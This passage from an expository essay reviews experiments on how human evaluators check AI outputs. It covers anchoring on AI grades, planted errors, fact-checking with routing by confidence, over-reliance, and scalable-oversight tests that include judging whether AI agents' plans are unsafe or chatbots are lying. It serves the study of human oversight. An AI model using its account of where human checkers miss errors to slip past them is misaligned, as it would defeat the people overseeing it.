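The programming questions come closest to checking a critique. Each came with a proposed program and an argument about whether the program was correct, and experts had identified what was wrong with the bad arguments. When the argument reached the wrong verdict, the best model correctly explained the problem 77% of the time, and human experts 60%. When the argument reached the right verdict for the wrong reason, the best model's rate fell to 40% and the experts' to 26%. The true rates may be higher, because the researchers compared each explanation with only one expert's description, and experts often disagreed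 about these arguments. But the size of the drop suggests that even experienced programmers will often fail to notice when a critique rejects a faulty program for a bad reason.

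## Wrong AI scores shown to expert graders: anchoring

Evaluators often see an AI's score or verdict as well as its reasons. The score can influence them even if they never check the reasons, because people tend to stay close to a number they have just seen, an effect called anchoring.

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman made anchoring famous in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?* (Collins, 2025) recounts their best-known demonstration. Participants watched a wheel of numbers from 0 to 100 that the researchers had rigged to stop at 10 or 65. They said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was above or below that number, and then estimated the percentage. Those who saw 10 estimated 25%, and those who saw 65 estimated 45%, even though the wheel seemed to stop at random and so gave them no evidence about the answer.

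The anchoring index measures how strong the pull is:

index = (mean judgement after high anchor − mean judgement after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor).

An index of 0 means the anchor made no difference, and an index of 1 means that judgements moved as far as the anchor did. For the wheel, the index is (45 − 25) / (65 − 10), or 0.36. Suppose one group of graders sees an essay with an AI's score of 5, and another sees the same essay with a score of 1. If their average grades are 4.2 and 2.2 (invented numbers), the index is (4.2 − 2.2) / (5 − 1), or 0.5.

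In 1995, Jacowitz and Kahneman proposed a way to choose anchors. A separate group first makes estimates without an anchor, and the researchers use the 15th and 85th percentiles of those estimates as the low and high anchors. This avoids absurd anchors and shows what people estimate without seeing a number.

### Why following advice can be rational

An index of 0.5 sounds like a serious bias, but it can also be the best possible use of advice. Suppose a grader's own judgement and the AI's score are both right on average, and their errors are independent, with standard deviations s(grader) and s(AI). The grader combines them by giving the AI a weight w:

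final grade = (1 − w) × own judgement + w × AI's score.

The variance of the error in the final grade is then

(1 − w)² × s(grader)² + w² × s(AI)²,

which is lowest when

w = s(grader)² / (s(grader)² + s(AI)²).

If the AI's and the grader's errors are equally large, the best weight w on the AI's score is 0.5, and the typical error falls by about 29%. If the AI's errors are half as large as the grader's, the best weight is 0.8. For graders who combine scores in this way, w is also the anchoring index, because changing the AI's score by one point changes the final grade by w points. An index of 0.5 could be too high, too low or exactly right, depending on how accurate the AI is.

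People seem to treat anchors partly as information. The meta-analysis *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* found that the effect remains large after correcting for publication bias, but is smaller or absent when the anchor is a random number or when people have incentives or help to resist it.

Collins uses the rational-advice argument against a 2022 study by Rastogi and colleagues, in which online workers predicted whether students would pass a class. The researchers told workers that an AI was 85% accurate, and the practice examples matched that figure, but it was only about 60% accurate in the main task of the second experiment. When the AI was wrong, workers who saw its predictions did worse than those who worked alone. Rastogi and colleagues took this as evidence of anchoring bias. Collins replies that the workers had good reason to trust the AI, and that they did better than unaided workers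 when it was right. The changes that made workers less likely to follow wrong predictions also made them less likely to follow right ones, so overall accuracy hardly changed.

A drop in accuracy on items where the AI is wrong therefore doesn't by itself show that people used its advice badly. Better evidence comes from cases where the evaluator could have known the AI was wrong.

### Teachers and a deliberately wrong grade

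*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's exercise in their own subject, with a list marking each of its five answers as correct or incorrect. The exercise already had a grade of 5 out of 10, which was always wrong. In the harsh version, four answers were correct, so the student deserved an 8. In the lenient version, only one was correct, so the student deserved a 2. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that the 5 came from a human colleague or from an AI.

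The teachers then gave their own grade, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair one. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be 3 points off. The table shows the average distance and how much the AI label changed it after adjustment for the teachers' characteristics, subject and county. The brackets contain 95% confidence intervals.

| Suggested grade | Human label | AI label | Adjusted difference |
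|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 | 0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

Teachers left more of the harsh error uncorrected when they thought it came from an AI. The adjusted difference was 0.30 points, or 22% of the distance with the human label, and the raw difference was 0.20 points, or 14%. Both differences are modest, but these were experienced teachers who could have worked out the right grade by counting the correct answers.

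The experiment doesn't measure anchoring itself, because every teacher saw a suggested score of 5 and none graded without a suggestion. Some of the distance may come from the teachers' own standards. For example, a teacher may dislike giving anyone a 2, which could explain why the distances were larger for lenient errors, whether the suggestion was labeled human or AI. Goulas and colleagues report that teachers corrected lenient errors equally well for the human and the AI, but teachers corrected lenient errors less well than harsh ones.

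The result for lenient grades is also imprecise. Its confidence interval includes an increase of 0.30, so this result alone can't rule out the effect found for harsh grades. However, Goulas and colleagues report a statistically significant difference between the two scenarios when they analyse them together.

They suggest that teachers took harshness as a sign of competence. Their evidence is hard to interpret, because teachers rated the AI as less able than the human colleague in both scenarios, although the difference was smaller when the grade was harsh. Teachers also rated the grader only after giving their own grade, so some may have been justifying a decision they had already made. In an interview for Dolan's *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (2026), Megalokonomou called the contrast between teachers' opinions of the AI and their behaviour the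 most surprising finding.

This finding is relevant to AI critiques because critiques point out faults. If people take an AI's severity as a sign of rigour, they may accept a false criticism more readily from an AI than from a person. This would cause false alarms rather than misses, and might have contributed to the lower ratings in OpenAI's summary experiment. But the teachers saw only a number, while a critique makes a claim that evaluators can check. A more direct test would show evaluators the same false critiques and change only whether they are labelled as written by a human or an AI.

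### Experts who saw scores and reasons

Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) tested *EduPanel*, an AI that rates teaching videos for a particular kind of learner and gives reasons for its scores. Twelve people with university degrees and teaching experience first rated 12 videos without help, scoring ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing, from 1 to 5. They then saw the AI's score and reasons for each of the 120 items, rated how far they agreed with the AI, and could change their own score.

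The researchers warned the experts that the AI could be wrong, but did not tell them that some scores had been changed on purpose. Each changed score differed from the AI's real score by at least two points. The researchers discarded eight changed scores that did not meet their criteria, leaving 26, of which 17 were too critical and 9 too generous.

On the 86 items with unaltered AI scores, the experts' mean error fell from 0.87 points to 0.73, and eight of the twelve experts improved. However, the ground truth came from a single researcher who had read the AI's comments. If the AI persuaded both this researcher and the experts of the same false claim, the experts would appear to have improved. Dong and colleagues therefore also used reference scores based only on the ratings the experts gave before seeing the AI's evaluations.

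| Reference for each item | Error before AI | Error after AI | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher's verdict | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.14 |
| Mean of first ratings, rounded | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.10 |
| Mean without highest and lowest | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| Median of first ratings | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Most common first rating | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.05 |

The improvement is smaller with these references, but they have the opposite flaw. Each expert's first rating helped set the reference, which makes the first ratings look more accurate than they were. A mistake that all the experts made would also be treated as correct. In one video about meiosis, a type of cell division, the narrator said that DNA is copied in a stage called prophase I, when it is copied before division begins. The AI caught this error, but all twelve experts had accepted the explanation as essentially correct. The researcher's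 verdict could reflect this correction, unlike a reference based on first ratings.

Even a perfect reference would not show that the AI caused the improvement, because no group rated the videos twice without it, and a second look alone might have helped. The experts also agreed with each other more after seeing the AI's output. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, rose from 0.38 to 0.50. Dong and colleagues treat this as further evidence that the AI helped experts reach consistent judgements. It is, but it does not show that the judgements were accurate, because agreement would also rise if the AI pulled everyone towards the same wrong score.

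### Did the experts notice the planted errors?

The experts agreed less with planted errors (2.73 out of 5 on average) than with correct AI scores (3.85). Dong and colleagues summarise this difference with an AUC (also called AUROC) of 0.77, which means that in random pairs of a planted error and a correct AI score, the planted error had the lower agreement rating 77% of the time, counting ties as half.

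If an agreement rating of 1 or 2 counts as a rejection, the experts rejected 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct scores. They rejected 55% of the planted errors that were four points off, but only 29% of those that were two points off. They also rejected fewer of the overly critical scores (40%) than of the overly generous ones (51%). One would expect this difference if people trust a harsh AI more, but it is based on only 26 items.

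Without planted errors, most of the experts' objections would probably be mistaken. Of the 86 untouched scores, 80 were within one point of the researcher's verdict. At the same rates, an expert would reject about 8 of these 80 and 3 of the other 6, which were wrong, so only about a quarter of the rejections would be justified.

Experts rarely moved their ratings towards the planted scores. They revised 21% of their 312 ratings on items with planted errors, or about 66. Dong and colleagues report that 17% of these revised ratings, or about 11, moved towards the planted score and away from the truth. That is under 4% of all ratings on these items. Dong and colleagues compare the 17% with the 16% of ratings that improved on items with correct AI scores, but the 16% is a share of all ratings, including those that experts left unchanged. About 154 ratings improved on the items with correct scores,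 and about 11 got worse on those with planted errors.

Experts who recognised an error usually left their own rating unchanged, which is the right response if that rating was sound. But they also revised only 17% of their ratings where the AI was right. Measured against the mean of first ratings, excluding the highest and lowest, the AI's error was 0.85, about the same as the typical expert's 0.87. If the AI's and experts' errors were independent, the experts should have given the AI's score about as much weight as their own. Some may therefore have relied on the AI too little, though they didn't know how accurate it was, and many of their ratings may have needed no change.

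### Checking values labelled as AI suggestions

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, studied a simpler judgement with far more people. They asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas figures, supposedly extracted by an AI, against tables from company reports. The researchers had written the figures themselves, so they knew which were wrong. Each worker checked ten figures. Only the last seven counted towards the results, and four of those were wrong.

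The workers' success depended heavily on the kind of error. They rejected 82% of values with a mistake such as a swapped digit and about 77% of those copied from the wrong year or category, but only 31% when they had to apply a rule about what counts as a company's emissions. One correct value also required specialist knowledge, and only 21% of workers accepted it. Evaluators can easily confirm a critique of a wrong digit, but they have much more trouble telling a real flaw from an invented one when the critique depends on a rule they don't understand.

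Beck and colleagues also varied three features of the task at random. One was whether the first three AI values were all correct or all wrong, with half the workers in each group. This made no meaningful difference to how workers judged the other seven values. The result suggests that first impressions of an AI don't always last, but the workers may never have noticed the early errors. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, students also failed to tell a good adviser from a bad one unless they learned the correct answers.

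Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of workers made no difference either. This differs from the findings in *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, but the bonus was only £0.75, and trying harder wouldn't help a worker who didn't understand the rules.

Some workers had to enter the correct value whenever they rejected the AI's. This extra work led them to reject fewer values, so they missed more errors but raised fewer false alarms. Their accuracy was slightly higher in the raw results (68% against 66%) and no different after adjustment for other factors. In OpenAI's summary experiment, evaluators could copy a critique with one click but had to write their own criticisms. A critic with that interface might cause false alarms for the same reason that the extra work caused missed errors, because in both cases agreeing with the AI was easier.

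In Beck and colleagues' study, workers with a favourable view of AI missed more of its errors and were less accurate. In the Greek experiment by Goulas and colleagues, teachers distrusted the AI but deferred to its harsh grades. These findings are compatible because the first study compared sceptics with enthusiasts, while the second compared an AI label with a human one. Sceptics could be better at catching errors even if an AI label makes people in general more deferential. Beck and colleagues did not randomly assign attitudes, and fewer than half of their workers had completed the attitude survey, so other differences between people may also explain their result.

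Beck and colleagues had no group that extracted the values without an AI suggestion, so their experiment shows which errors people miss when checking suggestions, but not whether they would have made fewer errors without them.

### Four people and one critique

A critique may also anchor graders even if it contains no score. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT write a detailed critique of one paper that the ICLR 2025 conference had rejected. They gave the critique to four researchers, who could also read the paper, and asked each for a rating. Their ratings were 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original reviewers had given 3, 6, 6 and 8. On the conference's scale, 5 is just below the threshold for acceptance and 6 is just above it.

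Wang and colleagues suggest that the critique's long list of strengths and weaknesses may have anchored the four people near the middle of the scale. But two of them did not open the paper and had only the critique to go on, and people with the same information tend to agree even without a bias. The four were also not the original reviewers, who had seen the authors' replies. Because the study used one paper and had no group that worked without the critique, its result justifies a larger experiment but is not evidence that critiques anchor people.

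When ChatGPT rated the paper from its own critique, it gave an 8. The critique therefore did not clearly imply a score of 5 or 6, and the human readers must have weighed the paper's strengths and weaknesses differently.

If critiques do make people's ratings more alike, averaging several ratings will help less. Suppose each of n people has an error with variance s², and the correlation between any two people's errors is r. Then

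variance of the error in the average = s² × (r + (1 − r) / n).

If four people make independent errors, each with variance s², the variance of their average score is 0.25 s². If a shared critique raises the correlation between their errors to 0.5, the variance rises to 0.625 s², and the four people are equivalent to only 1.6 independent ones. The critique can still be worthwhile if it makes each person much more accurate. But closer agreement among a company's evaluators does not necessarily mean they have become more reliable, especially if they all read the same critique.

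### Judging first and seeing the AI's view second

One remedy is to have evaluators record their own judgement before they see the AI's. The blog post *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* argues that people who see an AI's score first often just approve it. It cites a 2024 study by Agudo and colleagues in which seeing the AI's judgement first usually led people to agree with it even when it was wrong. Recording a judgement first prevents the AI's score from anchoring it and gives the company an independent verdict to compare with the AI's.

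However, an evaluator who is harder to mislead may also be harder to help. Suppose unaided evaluators are right on 70% of items and the AI on 80%. On 20% of items, only the AI is right, and on 10%, only the evaluator is. If evaluators see the AI first, they follow it on 80% of the items where only it is right and on 60% of those where only they would have been right. If they judge first, these rates fall to 50% and 20%. Their final accuracy (again with invented numbers) is then

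AI first: 70% + 0.8 × 20% − 0.6 × 10% = 80%,

judging first: 70% + 0.5 × 20% − 0.2 × 10% = 78%.

Judging before seeing the AI's advice reduces over-reliance from 6% of items to 2%, but it slightly lowers accuracy because evaluators also reject more good advice. If the AI were right on only 70% of items, with 15% in each group, accuracy would be 74.5% when evaluators judge first and 73% when they see the AI's advice first. The better order depends on how accurate the AI is and how well people can recognise its errors.

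The results for EduPanel fit this trade-off. The experts judged first, rarely moved towards a planted error, and rarely changed their ratings when the AI was right. But every expert worked in the same order, so the experiment can't show whether judging first made them cautious. Evaluators may also defend a verdict because they have already given it, a form of confirmation bias.

Judging first also takes extra time. All four people in Wang and colleagues' trial found it easier to assess the AI's critique than to write a full review, and they would lose much of that saving if they had to review the paper first. A company could ask for independent judgements on only a sample of items, or on those where a mistake would be most serious. It could also show the evidence an AI has found but hide its verdict, as Google DeepMind has tried with fact-checkers.

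*How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* warns that people who grade alone often apply complex criteria inconsistently or change them as they go. It proposes that experts decide what information a good answer should contain, and that an AI then check each answer for it. The experts would then set the standard without seeing the AI's score. But experts can only list what they know to look for, and none of the twelve who watched the meiosis video objected to its account of when DNA is copied.

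## Nine forms of help for fact-checkers: Google DeepMind's experiments

Jain and colleagues tested the idea that a verdict can't anchor evaluators who never see it. They had an AI check facts and showed people different parts of its report, from search results alone to a full argument with a verdict. Sophie Bridgers, one of the two lead researchers, said in a talk, *Scalable Oversight*, that they chose fact-checking because it is already hard for people and its right answers are less open to dispute than judgements of quality or preference.

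The AI's report is a critique when it concludes that a sentence is wrong. A report that finds the sentence accurate is more like a code review that finds no bugs, and quotations shown without a conclusion are only raw material for a critique.

### The task and the AI fact-checker

The researchers took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot Gemini, then called Bard, gave to users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers rated each sentence as accurate or inaccurate, and their majority verdict served as ground truth. The participants came from an online pool and needed no fact-checking experience. They could search the web, and on average a single participant rated 75.1% of the sentences correctly.

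The AI fact-checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers trained on human demonstrations. It split a sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. A sentence counted as accurate only if all its claims did.

In a sample report, the AI checks a sentence about strawberries as a source of vitamin C. It quotes one source saying that adults need 40 mg a day and another saying that 100 g of strawberries contain 58.8 mg. It reasons that strawberries are a good source and gives the verdict "accurate" with 95% confidence. A third quotation says that fresh strawberries generally contain between 5 and 50 mg per 100 g, but the AI leaves this range out of its reasoning. The verdict is probably right, but someone who reads only the reasoning would not learn that the sources disagree.

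The researchers ran the AI 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted reports and took the most common verdict among the rest. The AI's confidence was the share of the remaining reports that agreed with that verdict, so if 20 of 33 rated a sentence accurate, the confidence was 61%. The verdicts were right for 87.7% of the sentences.

### Leaving the least certain sentences to people

The AI was much more accurate than the participants, so replacing its verdicts with theirs would have made the results worse. But the AI's confidence was a fairly good guide to its accuracy. Jain and colleagues therefore used a method called routing by confidence, accepting the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and using the participants' verdict otherwise.

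The rule left 280 sentences, or 14.6%, to people. The AI was right about only 60.5% of these. The participants, who had no help at this stage, were right about 71.3% when the researchers took the majority verdict of the five or six people who had rated each sentence. The accuracy of the whole system is

AI's accuracy + share left to people × (people's accuracy on that share − AI's accuracy on it),

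which gives 87.7% + 0.146 × (71.3% − 60.5%) = 89.3%.

This is complementarity, since neither the AI nor the participants reached 89.3% alone. Routing also takes only 15% of the human labour of checking every sentence. Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis found that people usually make results worse when they work with an AI that is better than they are. Routing avoids this by asking people only about items on which they are better than the AI.

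However, the researchers chose the 62% threshold because it gave some of the best results on these same 1,918 sentences, and a threshold chosen this way will usually do a little worse on new ones. The result didn't depend much on the exact threshold, since a range of thresholds below 74% also beat the AI alone. Routing at 62% also worked again with new human ratings, but those were for the same sentences, so we can't tell whether the AI's confidence would be as good a guide elsewhere.

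### What the nine groups saw

The researchers then asked whether the AI could help people with the sentences on which it was least reliable. Ten separate groups of participants rated the 611 sentences for which the AI's confidence was 75% or lower. One group had no help, and each of the others saw a different display:

- One group saw only the search queries and their results.
- Another also saw the evidence, meaning the quotations that the AI had selected, with links to their sources.
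- Six groups saw different combinations of the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence. Four of these displays included the verdict, either alone or with other parts of the report.
- The last group saw two opposed cases, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was not.

A program checked that every quotation came word for word from the search results. The researchers warned participants that the AI's claims, summaries and verdicts could be wrong, and that a genuine quotation could still be irrelevant or come from a bad source.

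The main results cover the 280 sentences that routing leaves to people. Individual participants were right 67.3% of the time without help and 73.3% of the time with search results and evidence, the only display that did significantly better than no help (p = 0.023). Accuracy was 68.7% with search results alone. It was lowest with the opposed cases, at 64.9%, but not significantly lower than without help.

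With nine comparisons, one result this strong could easily arise by chance. If no display had any effect and the comparisons were independent, the probability of at least one p-value of 0.023 or lower would be 1 − 0.977⁹, or about 19%. This is only a rough guide because the comparisons share one unaided group. The evidence group also did significantly better than the group that saw the verdict and confidence, but not significantly better than most of the other groups. The experiment provides stronger support for the claim that some displays mislead people than for the claim that showing evidence works best.

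### Accuracy when the AI was right and when it was wrong

In her talk, Bridgers described how a gain in overall accuracy can hide a loss on the items where the AI is wrong. The table shows an example from one of the displays. Its last row is partly an estimate, based on that group's overall accuracy and the paper's statistical model.

| Help | AI right | AI wrong | All 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
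| None | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | about 87% | about 43% | 69.8% |

One caption in the paper gives the unaided accuracy as 69.3%, while the text and appendix give 67.3%. Since the AI was right about 60.5% of these sentences, the two parts should combine to

0.605 × 71.3% + 0.395 × 61.5% = 67.4%,

so 69.3% is almost certainly a misprint. With the correct figure, evidence raised accuracy by 6 points, not 4.

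Participants who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did best when the AI was right and worst when it was wrong. This is over-reliance in the strict sense, because without help they would have been right about more than 60% of the sentences the AI got wrong. Adding the AI's confidence to this display hardly reduced the harm. Participants still followed the verdict too often, even though the confidence was at most 62% on every sentence the AI got wrong, close to the 50% that would mean its reports were evenly split. Showing the verdict and confidence without the reasoning did less harm, but the harm was still significant. Showing the verdict alone did no significant harm.

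The evidence helped when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. This is a little surprising, because the AI had selected the quotations in a report that reached the same verdict, so a wrong verdict might have come with misleading quotations. Perhaps people could read a quotation and draw a different conclusion from the AI's. But the experiment was too small to rule out a loss of a few points.

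Jain and colleagues also measured under-reliance. People in the evidence group were wrong about roughly 21% of the sentences that the AI got right. But they never saw the AI's verdict, so they can't have rejected it. They may have misread good evidence, or the quotations may not have been enough to settle the question.

### Why routing changes which help is best

The best display depends on how often the AI is right. Let a be the share of sentences that the AI gets right. If the rates in the table stay the same, evidence gives an accuracy of 79.3% × a + 64.0% × (1 − a), while reasoning with a verdict gives about 87% × a + 43% × (1 − a). The two accuracies are equal when a is about 73%. On the 280 uncertain sentences, a is 60.5%, so evidence gives higher accuracy.

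Across all 1,918 sentences, the AI's accuracy, a, is 87.7%. At the same rates, people would then be right about 82% of the time with reasoning and a verdict, and 77% with evidence. In practice, people would probably do better on the easier sentences, but the calculation shows why a company that tested its displays on all the sentences might choose the wrong one for those it gives to people. The more persuasive display does better mainly where people are least needed, since the AI alone would be right more often than people using either display.

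### Paying for accuracy

People may follow an AI because checking its claims is tedious. To see whether money would help, the researchers repeated three of the conditions and offered to double participants' hourly pay if at least 80% of their ratings were correct.

The bonus seemed to make unaided participants more careful with harder sentences. Their accuracy on sentences that the AI got wrong rose from 61.4% to 67.1% (p = 0.049), though their overall accuracy did not rise significantly. The bonus did not stop over-reliance, however. Participants who could earn it and saw reasoning and a verdict were right about only roughly 40% of the sentences that the AI got wrong, according to the statistical model. The far smaller bonus in Beck and colleagues' study had made no difference.

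Among participants who could earn the bonus, accuracy rose from 68.9% to 72.4% with evidence. This gain was smaller than the earlier one and could have been due to chance. The comparison is also weaker than the original because the researchers tested the evidence display a week after the unaided condition.

Participants took longer with every form of help than without it, and search results alone slowed them down most. Jain and colleagues suggest that people with evidence spent more time reading the quotations and visiting the sources. The AI's help therefore has to improve verdicts enough to justify the extra time. OpenAI's summary critiques, by contrast, had added no measurable time.

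### Practised raters

The researchers later ran another wave of experiments, open to everyone in the pool. Single participants without help judged 82.7% of all the sentences correctly, up from 75.1% in the first wave. On the 280 uncertain sentences, they were right 74.1% of the time, up from 67.3%.

Evidence no longer made a significant difference on these sentences. The full display, with evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence, lowered accuracy from 74.1% to 70.0% (p = 0.004). In the earlier experiment, people who saw it had done about as well overall as people without help, because its benefits and harms roughly cancelled out. By the last wave, people were doing better alone, so they had more correct answers that following the AI could turn into wrong ones.

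Jain and colleagues attribute the improvement to practice, both on this task and on similar tasks for other teams. This is plausible and would explain why the evidence became less useful, since people who have learned to find good sources have less need for quotations someone else has found. But participants were not randomly assigned to get more practice, so those who kept coming back may have been better at the task from the start. Participants could also take part in several experiments, so some of the unaided ratings may have come from people who had learned from the AI's reports.

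Majority voting also didn't help when people saw the full display. Jain and colleagues report the routed system's accuracy with single ratings and with majority verdicts, from which one can calculate the effect of voting on the 280 sentences. Without AI help, taking a majority raised accuracy from 74% to about 78%. With the full display, accuracy was 70% for single ratings and about 69% for the majority. One would expect this if the AI's verdict had led people to make the same mistakes.

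### How much of the gain is due to evidence?

The best result in the paper is 91.3%, for a system that left the 280 uncertain sentences to people who saw search results and evidence. The same system with unaided people had reached 89.3%, and the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.001). However, the researchers collected the assisted ratings after the unaided ones and invited everyone who had taken part before. The last wave gives a better idea of what people could do without help once they had practised.

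| Ratings of the 280 sentences | Average ratings per sentence | Majority correct | Accuracy of whole system |
|---|---|---|---|
| First wave, no help | 5.5 | 71% | 89.3% |
| Later, evidence | 6.4 | 85% | 91.3% |
| Last wave, no help | 3.6 | 78% | 90.3% |
| Last wave, evidence | 3.6 | 80% | 90.5% |
| Last wave, full display | 3.6 | 69% | 88.9% |

The majority figures for the last wave are calculated from the accuracy of the whole system, so they may be off by about a point.

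Between the first and last waves, the accuracy of the system with unaided people rose by one point, half of the headline gain. The other point can't all be credited to evidence either, because the system that reached 91.3% used more ratings per sentence. If people were each right 75% of the time and their errors were independent, a majority vote of three would be right 84% of the time and a majority vote of seven 93%. Real errors overlap, so extra ratings help less than this, but they probably help somewhat. Individual participants in the evidence wave were right 75.1% of the time, only one point more than unaided participants in the last wave.

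This comparison is imperfect because the people in the last wave may have had even more practice than those in the evidence wave. To measure the effect properly, the researchers would have needed unaided ratings from the same time as the assisted ones.

They did have such ratings in two other experiments. With less practised participants, evidence raised the accuracy of single ratings on the 280 sentences by 6 points. These are 14.6% of all the sentences, so the whole system's accuracy would rise by about 0.9 points. In the last wave, the difference was only 0.2 points and could have been due to chance. Evidence therefore probably added up to about one point for people new to the task and little or nothing for practised people. Routing accounts for more of the improvement over the AI alone, adding 1.6 points with unaided participants in the first wave and 2.6 in the last.

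### Other tasks and other forms of help

Rishub Jain, the other lead researcher on the DeepMind study, led two later studies of whether these results extend beyond fact-checking. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared people with GPT-5-mini on questions about subjects including science, long texts and deception. Routing by confidence raised accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.3%, a difference far too small for the study to detect reliably.

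The researchers found two reasons for this. People were right where the AI was wrong on only 8.9% of the items, so even perfect routing could not have added more than that. The AI's confidence was also a poor guide to which items those were. On tasks that involved spotting deception, it was no better than chance at separating the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, so a company that used it to decide which suspicious behaviour people should review would do no better than choosing at random.

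Xu and colleagues also showed people the AI's two most likely answers, with explanations, for the items on which it was least confident. Human accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's own 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 points where the AI was right and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where it was wrong. The help didn't make people significantly better at catching the AI's errors, but it didn't make them worse either, so this isn't over-reliance in the strict sense, although Xu and colleagues call it that.

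A larger study, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), did find a loss. It collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items. People judged, for example, whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe or a chatbot was lying. The study combined three people's answers to each item. Without help, these groups of three were right on 62.5% of the items, and the AI model Claude Sonnet was right on 65.3%. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have been right on 78.0%, so there was much more room for complementarity than in the previous study.

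The researchers tried two forms of help. One showed up to three possible answers from Sonnet in random order, with a reason for each but no confidence ratings. The other used the model Gemini to divide the question into parts and fill in the ones it was confident about. The table shows each group's accuracy on all items and on the items the AI model got wrong.

| Help | AI wrong, without help | AI wrong, with help | All items, with help |
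|---|---|---|---|
| Three possible answers (Sonnet) | 36.7% | 20.6% | 61.7% |
| Question in parts (Gemini) | 36.2% | 21.8% | 64.5% |

People corrected far fewer of the AI's errors, but where the AI was right, their accuracy rose by 7.3 points with the three answers and by 11.5 with the divided questions. Overall accuracy changed by no more than two points, so an average over all the items would have hidden most of the effect. The drop in corrections is a serious problem for a system that relies on people to catch what the AI misses, because the system could have used the AI's answer wherever the AI was right.

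Neither study tested giving people evidence without answers. Shi and colleagues call that approach a promising starting point, citing the DeepMind result. One of their own results points the same way. On a set of factual questions, the three possible answers lowered people's accuracy by 26.3 points. The AI that wrote those answers could not search the web, so people received confident explanations without sources. However, the researchers did not randomly assign people to the forms of help, so differences between the groups may explain part of these results.

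Routing did no better when Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of datasets, models and confidence measures. Even when they chose the best routing rule for each combination after seeing the results, average accuracy was 0.3 points below that of the people or the AI, whichever was better. In the DeepMind system, the AI's confidence tracked its accuracy, and people did well where that confidence was low. Many tasks seem to lack one or both of these conditions.

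### An independent test of routing

A separate fact-checking experiment by economists, reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026), avoids some weaknesses of the DeepMind study. The researchers chose their routing rules using one group of 1,501 people and tested them on about 2,000 others. Participants judged statements based on Wikipedia. GPT-4o, without web access, gave them only the probability that a statement was true, which the researchers had adjusted to match how often such statements were true.

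| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People without AI help | 68.9% |
| People who see the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people without help | 74.7% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people who see its probability | 74.9% |

Routing again beat the AI alone. Showing people the AI's probability for the uncertain statements added only 0.2 points, which could have been due to chance (p = 0.44). This is unsurprising, because a probability near 50% contains little information. Evidence might still have helped, since a quotation the AI finds in a good source can settle a question that its probability leaves open.

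Participants in this experiment relied on the AI too little. When it was confident, they would have been right more often if they had adopted its answer. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this mainly to people's overconfidence in their own judgement. In the first group, for example, 29% of the statements that participants called definitely false were true.

The DeepMind participants had the opposite problem when they saw the AI's reasoning and verdict. The two findings are compatible because one concerns statements on which an AI was sure and usually right, and the other statements on which an AI was unsure and often wrong. A written argument may also persuade people more than a number does. Agarwal and colleagues told participants the correct answer after each statement, so the participants had some chance to learn how good they and the AI were.

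The AI models in both fact-checking experiments are now old. Agarwal and colleagues estimated the effect of replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026. The best policy would still leave some statements to people, though far fewer, and it would be negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide every case.

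## AI answers, counterarguments and research guidance: tests of confirmation bias

A company can hide a critic's verdict from its evaluators, but they still have to see the answer they are judging. If they expect the AI that wrote it to be right, they may show confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. They may look mainly for evidence that supports the answer, or give too little weight to evidence against it.

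### Chatting with an unreliable model

An early experiment on scalable oversight found little sign of this problem. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues had people answer multiple-choice questions while chatting with a language model that often made mistakes. Some questions came from MMLU, a set of exam questions on school, university and professional subjects. The rest came from QuALITY, which tests understanding of stories of about 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes for each QuALITY question, too little to read the story, so they relied on the model to find the relevant parts.

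| Who answers | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (earlier estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the model did much better than people or the model alone, a clear case of complementarity. But the model is weak by current standards, and only five people worked on each task. The results also leave out the best of the five, who had scored 84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY without help. Bowman and colleagues excluded them because sandwiching requires participants who lack some of the model's knowledge or skill. This also removed the people the model was least likely to help.

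Participants learned the correct answer after each question, which evaluators of AI outputs usually can't. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people adjusted their trust in an AI only when they had such feedback, so the feedback might have helped here too. However, participants' accuracy with the model rose by an average of only 0.7 points between the first and second halves of the work, so if they learned from the feedback, they did so early.

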